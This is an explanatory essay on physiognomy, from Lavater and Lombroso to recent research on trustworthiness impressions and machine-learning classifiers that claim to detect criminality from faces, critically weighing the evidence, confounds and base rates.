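# Judging character from faces and voices: the evidence, the products and the return of physiognomy

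## What physiognomy is and what is being claimed today

Physiognomy is the practice of inferring a person's lasting character from the fixed features of the face or body, for example a violent temper from a heavy jaw or dullness from a low forehead. People practised it in antiquity, and in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries many educated Europeans considered it a science or expected it to become one soon. Scientists dropped it in the twentieth century, but people now make similar claims for software. Developers have trained programs to estimate personality, political views or criminality from photographs, and users can ask a general AI model that accepts images which of two strangers looks more trustworthy.

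Pathognomy is the reading of passing feelings or intentions from movements and expressions. The Swiss pastor Johann Caspar Lavater (1741–1801), who did more than anyone to make physiognomy fashionable, insisted on keeping the two separate. His *Essays on Physiognomy* defined physiognomy as the knowledge of character at rest and pathognomy as the knowledge of character in motion. He compared them to a sum of money and the interest on it, since he believed the resting face shows what a man is in general and the moving face shows what he becomes at particular moments. He preferred to read the resting face because people can fake an expression but, he thought, not a skull, so pretence was a problem only for pathognomy.

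Lavater did not keep to his own distinction between physiognomy and pathognomy, the study of passing emotions. In *Physiognomic Fragments* (1775), he extended physiognomy to posture, gesture, clothes and household goods. He also based one of his main arguments for physiognomy on pathognomy. He reasoned that because anger swells the muscles, an angry mind and protuberant muscles must be cause and effect. This argument uses the effects of momentary anger to draw a conclusion about a man with an angry disposition.

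### A short history

Babylonian clay tablets list bodily features as omens. The oldest surviving Greek treatise on the subject, the *Physiognomonics*, dates from the fourth or third century BC and was attributed to Aristotle, though one of his followers probably wrote it. It distinguishes twelve kinds of nose and bases many of its links between body and character on comparisons with animals. Aristotle himself had been more cautious, writing in the *Prior Analytics* that one could infer character from features if one granted that body and soul change together and that each change has its own sign. Later physiognomists mostly assumed that these conditions held. They also contradicted one another, which weakened the profession's authority.

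An ancient story shows how hard it was to prove a physiognomist wrong. One examined Socrates and said he was sensual, intemperate and prone to rages. Socrates' pupils protested that this was plainly false, but Socrates answered that he had been born with all those vices and had mastered them by discipline. If physiognomists can always explain a wrong reading as a correct reading of a nature the person has since overcome, no observation can refute them.

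In 1586 the Italian scholar Giambattista della Porta published *De humana physiognomonia*, with woodcuts that used animals to illustrate human character. Maxwell's *Reading the Face*, a history of Lavater's influence on portrait photography, names those woodcuts as a main source for Lavater's line drawings. Lavater's volumes appeared between 1775 and 1778 and had reached sixteen German, fifteen French and twenty English editions by 1810. His case was fundamentally religious. He argued that moral and physical beauty ought to go together because God made man in his own image.

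His other argument was that everybody judges by appearances. He gives the example of a merchant sizing up a stranger who enters the shop, and asks, "What is it to the purpose whether his judgment be right or wrong?" A footnote quotes a supposed rule of civil law that, of two men suspected of a crime, the torturer should begin with the uglier. Lavater offered such cases in support of physiognomy, but while they are good evidence that people act on faces, they don't show that people are right to do so.

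Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an experimental physicist at Göttingen, wrote the sharpest reply, *On Physiognomy* (1778). He granted that the inner life leaves some trace on the body but doubted that anyone could pick it out, because the body also bears the marks of the outside world, including climate, illness, food and bad luck. The shape of a nose, he argued, could equally reflect a cold winter, dirty nappies or careless nurses. He suspected that the nobility owed their regular features to childhood conditions rather than to better minds or hearts. He also pointed out that character can change long after the bones have set. A clever man who falls on his head and becomes a fool keeps the same forehead. Lichtenberg gave more credit to pathognomy, the reading of passing emotions from expressions and gestures. In Michael Yonan's summary, he also objected that social circumstances help form character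 and that no skull could record them.

Around 1800 the physician Franz Joseph Gall looked for character in the bumps of the skull rather than in the face, a doctrine known as phrenology. The Italian army doctor Cesare Lombroso later applied the idea to crime. In *Criminal Man* (1911), his daughter Gina's summary of his work, Lombroso recalled opening the skull of a dead man, a reputed brigand, and finding a depression at the back like one seen in rodents. He called the insight "not merely an idea, but a revelation", and from this one skull he began to develop a theory that criminals were throwbacks to primitive humanity and lower animals. According to the US National Library of Medicine's *Promising Future, Complex Past*, Lombroso and other criminologists went on to list the outward signs of a criminal, including a sloping brow, a large jaw and a thin upper lip.

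In England, Francis Galton, a pioneer of statistics and the founder of eugenics, tried to find the criminal face by photography. Galton (1909) recalled in *Composite Portraits and Stereoscopic Maps* that the inspector of prisons had asked him to look for the features that went with different kinds of crime, "if there be any". He lined up portraits by the eyes and exposed the same plate to each in turn. With eight portraits and a total exposure of eighty seconds, each got ten. Features that most of the faces shared came out sharp, while those of only one man faded away. Galton reported in *Composite Portraits* that the blended murderers and robbers looked better than any of the men who went into them, and that the "villainous irregularities" had disappeared.

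Any blend of faces looks better than its components, as Galton noted, so the composites' good looks prove little. The absence of a shared mark is stronger evidence, because averaging should have preserved a jaw common to violent men. Galton instead wrote that the composites showed the man who is liable to fall into crime. His protégé, the statistician Karl Pearson, thought the result should have counted against the existence of a physical criminal type, as he wrote in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*.

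Charles Goring, a prison medical officer, then carried out a much larger test with Pearson's laboratory. He measured 96 traits in each of more than 3,000 English convicts, by the count in Wikipedia's *Charles Buckman Goring*, and published the results in 1913 as *The English Convict*. He concluded that there was no "anthropological criminal type". A newspaper report of the time, *Head of the Convict*, said his measurements "shatter" Lombroso's theory. In 1957, Edwin Driver more cautiously called the work a partial refutation. Goring still maintained, in a passage quoted by MDWiki's *Charles Buckman Goring*, that convicts were on average shorter, lighter and less intelligent than other people, and he recommended controls on reproduction.

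Physical anthropologists used the same measuring instruments to define races by the dimensions of face and skull. They linked those dimensions to intelligence and moral character, and ranked the races accordingly. Eugenicists used physiognomy, among other techniques, to decide who was fit to have children. Pearson rejected the idea of a criminal type but still believed that Galton's composite photographs of Jewish boys revealed a racial type. But a composite can at most show that members of a group look alike, which doesn't support ranking races by character. According to Erika Mills, an exhibition curator at the National Library of Medicine, physiognomy has existed for millennia, was considered legitimate in some periods, and was discredited in the twentieth century.

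### Four different claims

Current claims about reading people from their faces, voices and behaviour fall into at least four kinds. They differ in their inputs, their outputs and what it would take to check them.

| Claim | What goes in | What comes out | What a fair test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character from fixed facial form | Bone structure and proportions, with expression, grooming and camera held constant | A trait, meaning a lasting disposition | A measure of the trait by someone who has not seen the face |
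| Character from a photograph or recording | Everything the camera or microphone picked up | A trait | The same measure, and new pictures or recordings from a different setting |
| Passing emotion from movement | Changes in face, voice or posture over seconds | A state, meaning a passing condition | Independent evidence of what the person felt at that moment |
| Lying from behaviour | Face, voice, gestures or wording during a statement | A verdict on that statement | Knowledge of whether the speaker believed it |

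Only the claim about fixed facial form is physiognomy in the strict sense. People easily confuse it with the claim about photographs, since both involve inferring a trait from a picture of a face. But a photograph also shows things like a haircut, glasses or a half-smile, and it depends on the camera angle and on which picture the person chose to post. Maxwell recounts that Lavater ran into this problem when he compared an engraving of himself with his silhouette. He found more wisdom in the engraving, because the angle below the nose was wider, and less poetry, because the lower face stuck out less. A program that predicts extraversion from holiday photos may therefore work quite well without using bone structure, and proof that skulls carry no information about character would not refute its results.

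Emotions don't last as long as character traits. It is disputed whether each emotion has its own facial movement, as basic emotion theory holds, but even if a camera could detect anger perfectly, one angry minute would reveal little about a person's temper, because mild people sometimes get angry and irritable people are sometimes calm. To infer a trait from emotions, an observer would need to see the same person many times in many situations, which is a different kind of study from one of posed expressions in a laboratory.

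Lying is something a person does with a particular statement, not an emotion or a trait, so even a correct reading of fear or character does not establish who is lying. A truthful suspect may be terrified of not being believed, a practised liar may feel little, and a generally honest person can lie on one occasion. Someone who cites research on recognising smiles to support a test for honest employees is treating evidence about a momentary expression as evidence about a lasting trait.

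### Terms for weighing the evidence

*Consensus* is agreement among observers about how someone seems, and *accuracy* is agreement between a judgement and an independent measure of what the person is like or did. If nine in ten people say a stranger looks dishonest, consensus is high, but testing accuracy requires a separate measure, such as whether the stranger hands in a lost wallet. Lavater's merchant, right or wrong, shows only that people make such judgements.

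*Ground truth* is the label developers use to train a program or check its predictions. For "conscientious", the label might be a person's own questionnaire score or the average rating from strangers who looked at the photograph. If it is the strangers' rating, even a perfect program only reproduces first impressions. It predicts *apparent personality*, the personality that observers attribute to someone. Labels of crime have a similar weakness. Goring wrote of the type of person who "tends to be convicted of crime", but a conviction also depends on who gets caught and who can afford a good lawyer.

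Most research on personality uses the *Big Five* traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each is measured on a scale from low to high, usually with a questionnaire. Someone who agrees strongly with "I keep my things in order" gains points for conscientiousness.

*Correlation*, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures move together. Its square is the share of variance explained, meaning how much of the difference between people on one measure goes with differences on the other. A correlation of 0.3 between a face score and extraversion explains 9% of the variance. Suppose both measures follow a bell curve, and take people whose face score is one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above average, which is higher than about five-sixths of people. About 62 in 100 of them will be more extraverted than average,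 compared with 50 if the two measures were unrelated. The relationship is real, but it is a poor basis for deciding anything about an individual.

A *confound* is something other than the supposed cause that produces the correlation. If extraverts smile more in photographs, a program can identify them by their smiles while its makers credit the shape of the face. Lichtenberg's damp bedrooms and careless nurses are also confounds. Whether something is a confound depends on the claim. Smiling is a confound if the claim is that fixed facial features reveal extraversion, but it is legitimate evidence if the claim is only that photographs do.

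*Pairwise accuracy* is how often a system picks the right person from a pair in which only one has the trait. Shown one introvert and one extravert, a program with a pairwise accuracy of 80% gives the extravert the higher score in 80 pairs out of 100; chance is 50%. Researchers often report the same quantity as the "area under the curve", or AUC. A pairwise accuracy of 80% does not mean that the program labels 80% of people correctly, because the program only has to rank two people, exactly one of whom is known to be an extravert. To label a person on their own, it needs a cut-off score.

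The difference is easy to calculate if both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal spread. Let d be the distance between the two group averages in standard deviations, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Pairwise accuracy is then Φ(d/√2), so an accuracy of 80% requires d to be about 1.19. With a cut-off halfway between the averages, the share of people on the correct side is Φ(d/2), which is 72% for this d.

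Most uses outside the laboratory are harder still, because the two kinds of people are not equally common. The *base rate* is how common the property is in the population being screened. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 have it. The same program with the same cut-off flags about 36 of those 50 and about 262 of the other 950, so roughly 12% of the 298 people flagged have the property. Labelling everyone "no" would be correct for 95% of the 1,000. A higher cut-off would avoid flagging many of the 262 but would miss more of the 50.

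## How people judge character from faces, and how accurate they are

People decide what a stranger is like within a fraction of a second of seeing their face. *First impressions* (Willis and Todorov, 2006) reports five experiments that varied how long participants saw unfamiliar faces, with one experiment each for attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence and aggressiveness. Judgements made after 100 milliseconds correlated highly with those made without a time limit, and longer exposure did not significantly raise the correlation. The experiments compared impressions only with other impressions, so they did not test whether the judgements were accurate.

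### Valence and dominance

In *The functional basis of face evaluation*, Oosterhof and Todorov (2008) gave the most influential account of what goes into an impression of a face. They asked 55 people to describe faces in their own words and sorted the 1,100 or so descriptions into traits. Fourteen traits covered 68% of what people wrote. They added dominance and had 327 other people rate expressionless faces on these traits, then dropped two traits on which the raters hardly agreed.

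The ratings overlapped heavily. A face that looked responsible usually looked caring and attractive too. Oosterhof and Todorov used principal components analysis to find out how many separate judgements people were making. This method finds the weighted combination of ratings on which the faces differ most, then a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first component accounted for 63.3% of the variance. Every favourable trait counted towards it and every unfavourable one against it, so they called it *valence*, roughly how good or bad the person seems. The second accounted for 18.3%, and they called it *dominance* because dominance, aggressiveness and confidence had the largest weights.

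Trustworthiness was almost the same thing as valence. When Oosterhof and Todorov repeated the analysis without the trustworthiness and dominance ratings, trustworthiness still correlated at 0.92 with the first component, and dominance at 0.87 with the second. So when people in these experiments call a face trustworthy, they may mean little more than that it makes a good impression. This matters when researchers compare such ratings with specific acts like cheating on a test or taking a bribe.

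### Moving a face along a trait

Oosterhof and Todorov also worked out how to make a face look more or less trustworthy by a chosen amount. They began with a computer model built from three-dimensional laser scans of heads. The model represents each face as a mesh of points, and a principal components analysis of the points' positions reduces the face's shape to 50 numbers. Such models can also represent texture, the colouring and shading of the skin, but Oosterhof and Todorov left it out for simplicity and to avoid fitting quirks of their sample.

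In the model, any list of 50 numbers describes a face. Twenty-nine people rated 300 randomly generated faces for trustworthiness, and 25 people rated them for dominance. Let u be the direction of length one in the 50-dimensional space along which the average trustworthiness rating changed most, and let σ be the standard deviation of faces along it. If x is the list of numbers for some face, then x + kσu is the same face moved k standard deviations towards "trustworthy", and a negative k moves it the other way. The whole face changes at once, because the method does not assume that eyebrows matter more than chins. The direction for dominance was found in the same way, then rotated by 28 degrees so that moving a face along one dimension doesn't change its position on the other.

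To check the result, they made seven versions of each new face, ranging from 4.5 standard deviations below the starting point to 4.5 above. Ratings by 17 people followed the model's predictions, although the raters were better at telling apart untrustworthy-looking faces than trustworthy-looking ones.

Exaggerating the faces further, to 8 standard deviations, turned them into caricatures that showed what people had been responding to. Nineteen participants who sorted the faces by expression called the extremely untrustworthy-looking ones angry and the extremely trustworthy-looking ones happy, even though Oosterhof and Todorov had built the model from ratings of expressionless faces. As dominance increased, the faces went from feminine and baby-faced to masculine and mature.

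Oosterhof and Todorov explain these judgements as *overgeneralisation*. Noticing anger and keeping away is useful, and people are so ready to do it that they also react to a resting face whose structure merely resembles anger, for instance because the brows sit low. They then treat the apparent anger as a lasting disposition. Lavater reasoned in the same way when he inferred an angry character from an angry man's swollen muscles. On this account, people have a good reason to respond quickly to faces, but their response to a resting face may be inaccurate.

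This method uses the ratings as its ground truth. The 300 faces do not belong to real people, so there was no one whose honesty could be checked, and the "trustworthy" direction describes how the raters judged the faces. The same is true when researchers show faces made this way to general AI models.

### How far people agree

Averaging produces much of the strong agreement about faces that reports of this research often describe. Oosterhof and Todorov's averaged ratings, for example, had a reliability above 0.90, where 1 is perfect. If any two raters correlate at r, the reliability of the average of n raters is nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). With 50 raters and a correlation of only 0.20, the reliability is 0.93.

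A crowd's average impression of a face would be reproduced by a similar crowd, but one person's impression is a poor guide to another's. In *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces* (Rule, Krendl and colleagues, 2013), about 50 students rated the trustworthiness of strangers' faces. The averaged ratings had a reliability of about 0.92, while pairs of raters correlated at only about 0.20 on average, which means that one person's ratings explained about 4% of the variance in another's.

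*Do facial first impressions reflect a shared social reality?*, by Sutherland, Rhodes and colleagues, raises this problem for all models built on averages. Researchers have since started building models for individuals. Chicago Booth's *Do You Look Trustworthy?* describes work by Daniel Albohn, Stefan Uddenberg and Alexander Todorov, who used each participant's ratings to generate a photorealistic picture of what that participant found trustworthy. One person's picture showed a smiling, middle-aged White woman with big eyes, and another's showed an older, rather stoic Asian woman. People agreed more about femininity and masculinity than about trustworthiness. They also agreed fairly well once the researchers named a job, such as minding a child, fixing a car or managing money, but the face they would trust to mind a child differed from the one they would trust to fix a car.

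The two dimensions depend partly on how researchers analyse the ratings. Jones and colleagues (2021), in *To which world regions does the valence-dominance model of social perception apply?*, repeated the original rating study with 11,570 people in 41 countries. They found valence and dominance in every region when they used Oosterhof and Todorov's analysis, which forces the dimensions to be uncorrelated. But the results differed much more between regions when they used a method that lets the dimensions correlate.

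People also respond to different cues depending on the race of the face. In *Race Distorts How Faces Seem (Un)trustworthy* (August 2026), Klein, Lakshmi and colleagues built separate trustworthiness models for Black, White and East Asian faces from the ratings of 405 people in one study and 436 in another. They then used the model for each race to alter new male faces, and asked other people what expressions they saw. Untrustworthy-looking White faces looked angry, as the overgeneralisation account predicts. Untrustworthy-looking Black faces looked frightened and surprised, and East Asian ones seemed to show several negative emotions at once. Most of the raters were White, so these results may largely reflect White observers' stereotypes. A single trustworthiness direction for all faces would mix these different patterns.

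*Racial Prejudice Affects Representations of Facial Trustworthiness* reports that American students with more anti-Black prejudice or less contact with other groups were more inclined to treat typically White features as trustworthy. The study used samples of 206 and 386 students and built a separate model for each participant.

### Comparing impressions with behaviour

Researchers can use a trust game to measure trustworthiness independently of looks. One player, the trustor, can hand money to another, the trustee. The experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to give back. *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* (Jaeger, Oud and colleagues, 2022) reports a study that used this game at the University of Zurich. Each player started with 12 Swiss francs, and the trustor could send 10, which became 30. The 31 trustees played five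 rounds against anonymous partners and returned 6.78 francs on average; nine never returned anything. The researchers photographed the trustees with neutral expressions, all from the same distance, and cropped out hair and earrings.

Another 131 students then played as trustors, for real money, after seeing a photograph of each trustee. For 75 of these students, Jaeger and colleagues had shifted the faces 30% of the way towards a trustworthy or an untrustworthy prototype from Oosterhof and Todorov's model. The odds that a student sent the money were 2.7 times as high for the trustworthy-looking version of a trustee as for the untrustworthy-looking version of the same person.

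The remaining 56 students saw the unaltered photographs, and their choices were almost unrelated to how the trustees behaved. When a trustee's actual returns were one standard deviation higher, the odds of receiving the money were 1.05 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.23). The students earned an average of 257 francs across the 31 rounds, compared with an expected 260 for trusting at random and 310 for never trusting anyone. In a further study, 266 students earned more for accurately guessing how much each trustee returned, but they did no better, whether or not the hair was visible.

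Jean-François Bonnefon, Wim De Neys and others had earlier put accuracy in such games slightly higher, at about 55%, where chance is 50%. Jaeger and colleagues object that several of the earlier experiments reused one set of photographs, and that some picked the faces that previous participants had judged most accurately. Teams also differed on when people did better than chance. One found that they did so only for men's faces with the hair visible, while another found that they did so only with the hair cropped out, and were more accurate for women's faces.

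But the students' 1,736 decisions about unaltered photographs in the Zurich experiment were all about the same 31 people, which is too few to measure slight accuracy. Even if looks and behaviour were unrelated, a sample of 31 faces would produce a correlation beyond ±0.35 by chance one time in twenty. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.14 would take about 400 faces. So the experiment rules out the idea that people are good at judging behaviour from faces, but it can't distinguish slight accuracy from none.

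Rule and colleagues tested whether faces reveal more serious misconduct. Ratings of 15 executives convicted of fraud averaged 3.85 on a seven-point scale of trustworthiness, against 3.97 for 15 executives of similar rank with no conviction. Twenty-five American soldiers convicted of war crimes averaged 4.01, and 25 holders of the Purple Heart averaged 4.12, though the army gives that medal for wounds, so it isn't much of a measure of honesty. Finally, they photographed 46 students, gave them a timed test with a $100 prize, and watched through a one-way mirror as 26 of them kept writing after the bell. Cheating correlated at 0.06 with strangers' ratings of how trustworthy the students looked. Ratings of extraversion were more accurate, correlating at 0.30 with the students' own reports.

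None of the differences in trustworthiness was statistically significant, but the gaps for the executives and soldiers are equivalent to correlations of about 0.12 and 0.09, close to the pooled evidence. Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, combined the existing studies in two meta-analyses. Perceived and actual trustworthiness correlated at 0.14 across faces. An analysis by perceiver, which measures how far individual observers exceed chance, gave 0.27. Both results were statistically significant, but Foo and colleagues judged the accuracy "unlikely to be of practical utility".

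A correlation of 0.14 explains 2% of the variance. If both measures follow bell curves, about 56 in 100 people whose faces look one standard deviation more trustworthy than average will be more trustworthy than average. Of two strangers chosen at random, the one with the more trustworthy face is the more trustworthy person about 54 or 55 times in 100. This is close to the 55% from the early trust games, so the apparently conflicting experiments may all have been measuring the same very small effect with samples too small to measure it precisely.

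Even this small figure could overstate what faces reveal, because some studies compared different kinds of photographs. An earlier team had found that people rated America's most wanted criminals as less trustworthy than winners of the Nobel Peace Prize and other honours. Rule and colleagues repeated the comparison with minor celebrities who had been arrested. The celebrities scored lower than the laureates when shown in police mug shots (3.13 against 4.23) but not when shown in ordinary press photographs (4.02 against 3.96), so the difference came from the type of photograph.

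People's choice of picture also affects how accurately others judge them. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes a study in which participants guessed strangers' wealth correctly about 57% of the time from dating-site photographs, but only 51.5% of the time from photographs taken under standard conditions.

### Convicted politicians and wide faces

The most striking positive result concerns corruption. In *Inferring Whether Officials Are Corruptible From Looking at Their Faces* (2018), Chujun Lin, Ralph Adolphs and Michael Alvarez of the California Institute of Technology ran four studies with 325 participants in total, and registered their plans before collecting data. They began with photographs of 72 American federal and state legislators, all smiling white men. Half had been convicted of offences in office such as bribery or embezzlement.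 The researchers matched each of them with a randomly chosen man with a clean record who held the same kind of office in the same state and was within 12 years of his age. Participants saw each face for one second and rated how corruptible, dishonest, selfish, trustworthy and generous the man looked.

In a Caltech study, participants judging politicians by their faces rated men convicted of corruption as more corruptible, dishonest and selfish than colleagues without convictions. They told the two groups apart with nearly 70% accuracy, according to OCCRP's *New Study at Caltech Says Politicians' Faces Can Reveal Corruption*. Medical Xpress notes that pooling many people's answers improves accuracy a great deal, so a single observer would do worse. A repeat of the study with local officials who had broken campaign finance laws found the same pattern. Participants rated the offenders about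 as competent, ambitious and masculine as their colleagues.

Lin, Adolphs and Alvarez matched their photographs much more carefully than the studies that compared mug shots with portraits. But they used convictions to identify corrupt politicians, and the people who investigated, prosecuted and convicted a politician had all seen his face and may have been influenced by it. A corruptible-looking politician may also be offered more bribes. The researchers raise both possibilities, along with a third, that the face really does reflect character, and their data can't separate the three.

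The even split between guilty and innocent also makes the observers' judgments look more reliable than they would be if corruption were rare. If 10 of 1,000 officials were corrupt and observers were right about 70% of each group, they would pick out 7 of the corrupt officials and 297 of the 990 honest ones. About 2% of the officials they accused would be guilty.

In their last study, Lin, Adolphs and Alvarez digitally altered the photographs and found that men looked more corruptible with wider faces. They chose to test width because earlier studies had reported that people find men with wider faces less trustworthy and more threatening. Other researchers had claimed that such men really are more aggressive. They used the facial width-to-height ratio, which is the distance between the cheekbones divided by the distance from the upper lip to the brow. In 2008 researchers at Brock University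 in Canada linked this ratio to aggressive play among ice hockey players. The proposed explanation was testosterone, which people associate with aggression and which may also affect the shape of the face. The finding seemed to support the physiognomists' long-standing claim that fixed facial features, such as bone structure, are related to behaviour.

The claim has not held up well. A decade after the hockey study, Lin, Adolphs and Alvarez wrote that it was still not known whether the ratio was associated with actual behaviour. In 2017 the psychologist Michal Kosinski had compared the ratio with 55 questionnaire measures, including personality and impulsiveness, in more than 137,000 people and found no substantial link with any of them. Questionnaires don't measure aggressive acts such as hockey fouls, so a link with physical aggression in some groups of men could still exist. But if testosterone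 explained both wide faces and misconduct, one would expect the convicted politicians to have looked more masculine than their colleagues, and they did not.

The facial width-to-height ratio is also a rather crude description of what people respond to. In the experiments of *How components of facial width to height ratio differently contribute to the perception of social traits*, participants trusted vertically shorter faces less, which fits the idea that people distrust faces with a high ratio. But they also trusted narrower faces less, even though narrowing a face lowers the ratio.

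### The kernel of truth

Some psychologists believe that first impressions contain a "kernel of truth". They accept that accuracy is low but argue that it is above zero and needs explaining. Foo and colleagues' averages support them. Impressions were more accurate for aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than for honesty, criminality or financial dealings. In *Men's Sexual Faithfulness Judgments May Contain a Kernel of Truth*, two different samples of men were shown pairs of women, and both did better than chance at picking the one who had reported no affairs. *Evidence for a Kernel of Truth in Children's Facial Impressions* reports that people could judge from a face which children were nice, but not which were shy.

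A face could come to match a character in at least three ways. Genes or hormones might shape both, as in the testosterone hypothesis. People might also make their impression of someone come true by how they treat him. If everyone distrusts a hard-faced boy, he may get few chances to be trustworthy and little reward for it. Finally, habitual expressions might change the face. Someone who scowls for forty years may show a trace of the scowl in a supposedly neutral photograph.

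Of these, the self-fulfilling route has the best evidence for its first step. In *How trait impressions of faces shape subsequent mental state inferences*, Lin, Keles and colleagues (2025) gave participants a situation and a stranger's neutral face and asked what the stranger was feeling or thinking. Ratings of the faces on 13 traits by other participants predicted the answers for all 60 mental states studied, with an average correlation of 0.88 between predicted and actual ratings. When the researchers digitally altered a face to change the impression it made, the answers changed too, so people interpret the same person in the same situation differently because of the face. The paper suggests that people may assume an introverted-looking person doesn't want company and leave that person alone, increasing the isolation, but the experiments did not follow anyone long enough to test this.

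Jaeger and colleagues summarise critics' evolutionary argument against the kernel-of-truth view. If a facial feature reliably marked trustworthy people, selfish people with that feature would receive trust without earning it. They would prosper, and the feature would stop being informative. The argument is strongest against fixed features that carry no disadvantage, and weaker against habitual expressions, which people acquire by behaving in a certain way.

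Observers could agree about a person's character even if faces revealed nothing about it. Cook, Eggleston and Over, in *The cultural learning account of first impressions*, argue that people learn to associate looks with traits, often from cultural messages. If so, people who grow up with the same stories and pictures would make the same mistakes. Others think that at least some of these associations are innate, and Over and Cook describe the question as unsettled. But an innate association could be just as wrong as a learned one, so the answer would not show whether these judgments are accurate.

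Even if the kernel of truth exists, it would do little to support physiognomy. Only the route through genes or hormones makes fixed features a sign of character, and its best-known example has held up worst. In the self-fulfilling case, the face predicts behaviour because other people have treated the person according to it, and relying on the face again would add to the harm. The practical value is small in any case. The men who did better than chance when judging pairs of women showed no accuracy when they rated women one at a time, as anyone judging a single person must.

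### What impressions do anyway

The Zurich trust game shows most clearly that faces affect decisions whether or not they are informative, because the researchers changed the face but kept the person's behaviour the same. Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mostly correlational. Sutherland and Young (2022) cite findings that a trustworthy-looking face can predict consumers' choices and the outcome of online loan requests, and Over and Cook include hiring among the decisions faces can influence.

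Elections have attracted the most research. In many countries, candidates who look more competent to people who have never heard of them win more often than chance, even when those people see each photograph for only a tenth of a second. The effect is modest and varies between studies. Lin, Adolphs and Alvarez, in *Cultural effects on the association between election outcomes and face-based trait inferences* (2017), discuss earlier work in which the candidates whom Korean participants found more competent-looking won 62% of American races but only 50% of Korean ones. In their own study, with 40 Caucasian and 40 Korean participants, candidates who looked more competent were more likely to win in both countries. Candidates who looked more corrupt lost about 52% of races in Korea, but looking corrupt had no significant association with results in the United States.

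A correlation between looks and votes doesn't prove that voters chose by looks. Strong parties may recruit more presentable candidates, and well-funded campaigns can pay for better photographers. The correlation also isn't evidence that competent-looking candidates perform better in office, since the outcome in these studies is the choice of voters who could see the candidates' faces.

In 2015, John Paul Wilson and Nicholas Rule compared convicted murderers in Florida and found that those with less trustworthy-looking faces were more likely to have been sentenced to death than to life imprisonment. Because the men sentenced to death might have committed worse crimes, and something of this might have been visible in their faces, Wilson and Rule also looked at people who had been sentenced and later exonerated. Among these innocent people, too, those who looked less trustworthy were more likely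 to have been sentenced to death.

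## Software that claims to see criminality or sexual orientation in photographs

People who judge strangers' characters from their faces do only slightly better than chance, but software might detect things that people miss. Wu and Zhang (2016), two computer scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, raised this possibility after training programs to tell convicted criminals from other men. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, a reply that reprints their original paper, they argued that a program has no prejudices, never gets tired and might find "very delicate and elusive nuances" in a face. A year later, two Stanford researchers reported that software could tell gay people from straight people in dating-site photographs. Both teams' programs scored well above chance, and people have argued ever since about what the programs were detecting.

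### From a photograph to a label

Most studies of this kind follow the same five steps, and a confound can enter at each of them.

1. Researchers collect photographs and give each one a label, such as "convicted" or "gay". If the pictures with one label come from a different source than the rest, then cameras, lighting, clothes and occasion all differ along with the label. The labels may also be wrong.
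2. Software finds the face, cuts away most of the rest and scales the result to a standard size. Cropping can remove a collar, but not make-up, glasses, a half-smile or a tilted head.
3. A neural network turns the cropped picture into a list of numbers, x. Researchers often use a network that was built to recognise the same person in different pictures. Such a network ought to discard expression and lighting, but some of both gets through.
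4. Researchers fit a classifier to the numbers. A common choice is logistic regression, which gives the probability of the label as 1/(1 + e^−(b + w·x)), where w is a list of weights and b a constant. Fitting means choosing w and b so that the probabilities match the known labels as closely as possible. A number that goes with the label gets a weight whether it reflects a jaw or a lamp.
5. Researchers test the classifier on photographs they held back. This shows whether it merely memorised individual faces. It doesn't expose a confound, because the held-back photographs come from the same sources as the others.

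Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, showed how misleading it can be to test a classifier only on pictures from the collections used to train it. They labelled 1,721 police mug shots "criminal" and 1,721 pictures from a public collection of faces "non-criminal", and trained a simple classifier on 60% of them. It labelled 95.86% of the remaining pictures correctly. They then tried it on 689 portraits from a third collection, expecting that almost none of the people in it had a conviction. The classifier labelled 63% of the portraits criminal, because it had only learned to tell the first two collections apart.

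### Convicts and company portraits

Wu and Zhang used 1,856 ID-style photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without beards or scars. They labelled 730 of the men criminals. Of these photographs, 330 came from published notices of wanted suspects and the rest from a city police department. The other 1,126 photographs came from the web. Wu and Zhang cropped the faces, converted them to greyscale and evened out the brightness. Their best program, a neural network, classified 89.51% of the men correctly, with a pairwise accuracy of 95%. Calling every man a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time.

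They also checked for errors by assigning the labels at random. Accuracy fell to 48%, and they concluded that the two groups must really differ. They do, but the difference may not be in the faces. Random labels also mix up the sources of the photographs, so a program that only recognised police pictures would have dropped to chance too. They also added visible noise to the pictures to drown out camera traces, and the network's accuracy fell to 76.88%. Programs that used only the positions of landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, still scored 77% to 79% on the noisy pictures, so camera traces probably can't explain the whole result.

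Facial expression could explain much more. The criminals' pictures were government ID portraits, while most of the non-criminals' were portraits taken for the websites of organisations such as estate agents and law firms, where people usually want to look approachable. Wu and Zhang found that, on average, the criminals' upper lips were 23.4% more curved, the angle between lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was 19.6% smaller, and the inner corners of the eyes were 5.6% closer together. A slight smile widens the mouth and flattens the upper lip, so faint smiles among the non-criminals could produce the first two differences.

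Critics suggested this at the time. Wu and Zhang answered that they had controlled for obvious expressions but not for very faint ones. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the typical non-criminal faces but found them somewhat more relaxed than the criminal ones. That difference may be enough for a program that measures mouths to tell the two groups apart.

Critics also pointed to the white collars that some of the men wore. Wu and Zhang replied that the programs were given only the cropped faces, so the collars themselves could not have affected the results. But they conceded that the collars revealed a difference in social class, which they had been unable to control for because the police data were confidential. About half of the non-criminals had university degrees. They guessed that accuracy would drop if the groups were matched for class. Lichtenberg had made much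 the same objection to Lavater.

Using convictions as labels is another problem, and Wu and Zhang admitted that taking them at face value was "a serious oversight". As with the convicted politicians, the men's looks may have influenced the people who convicted them, in which case the program partly reproduces those people's first impressions. A wanted suspect may also not be guilty. The paper's counts of violent and non-violent offenders add up to 771 rather than 730.

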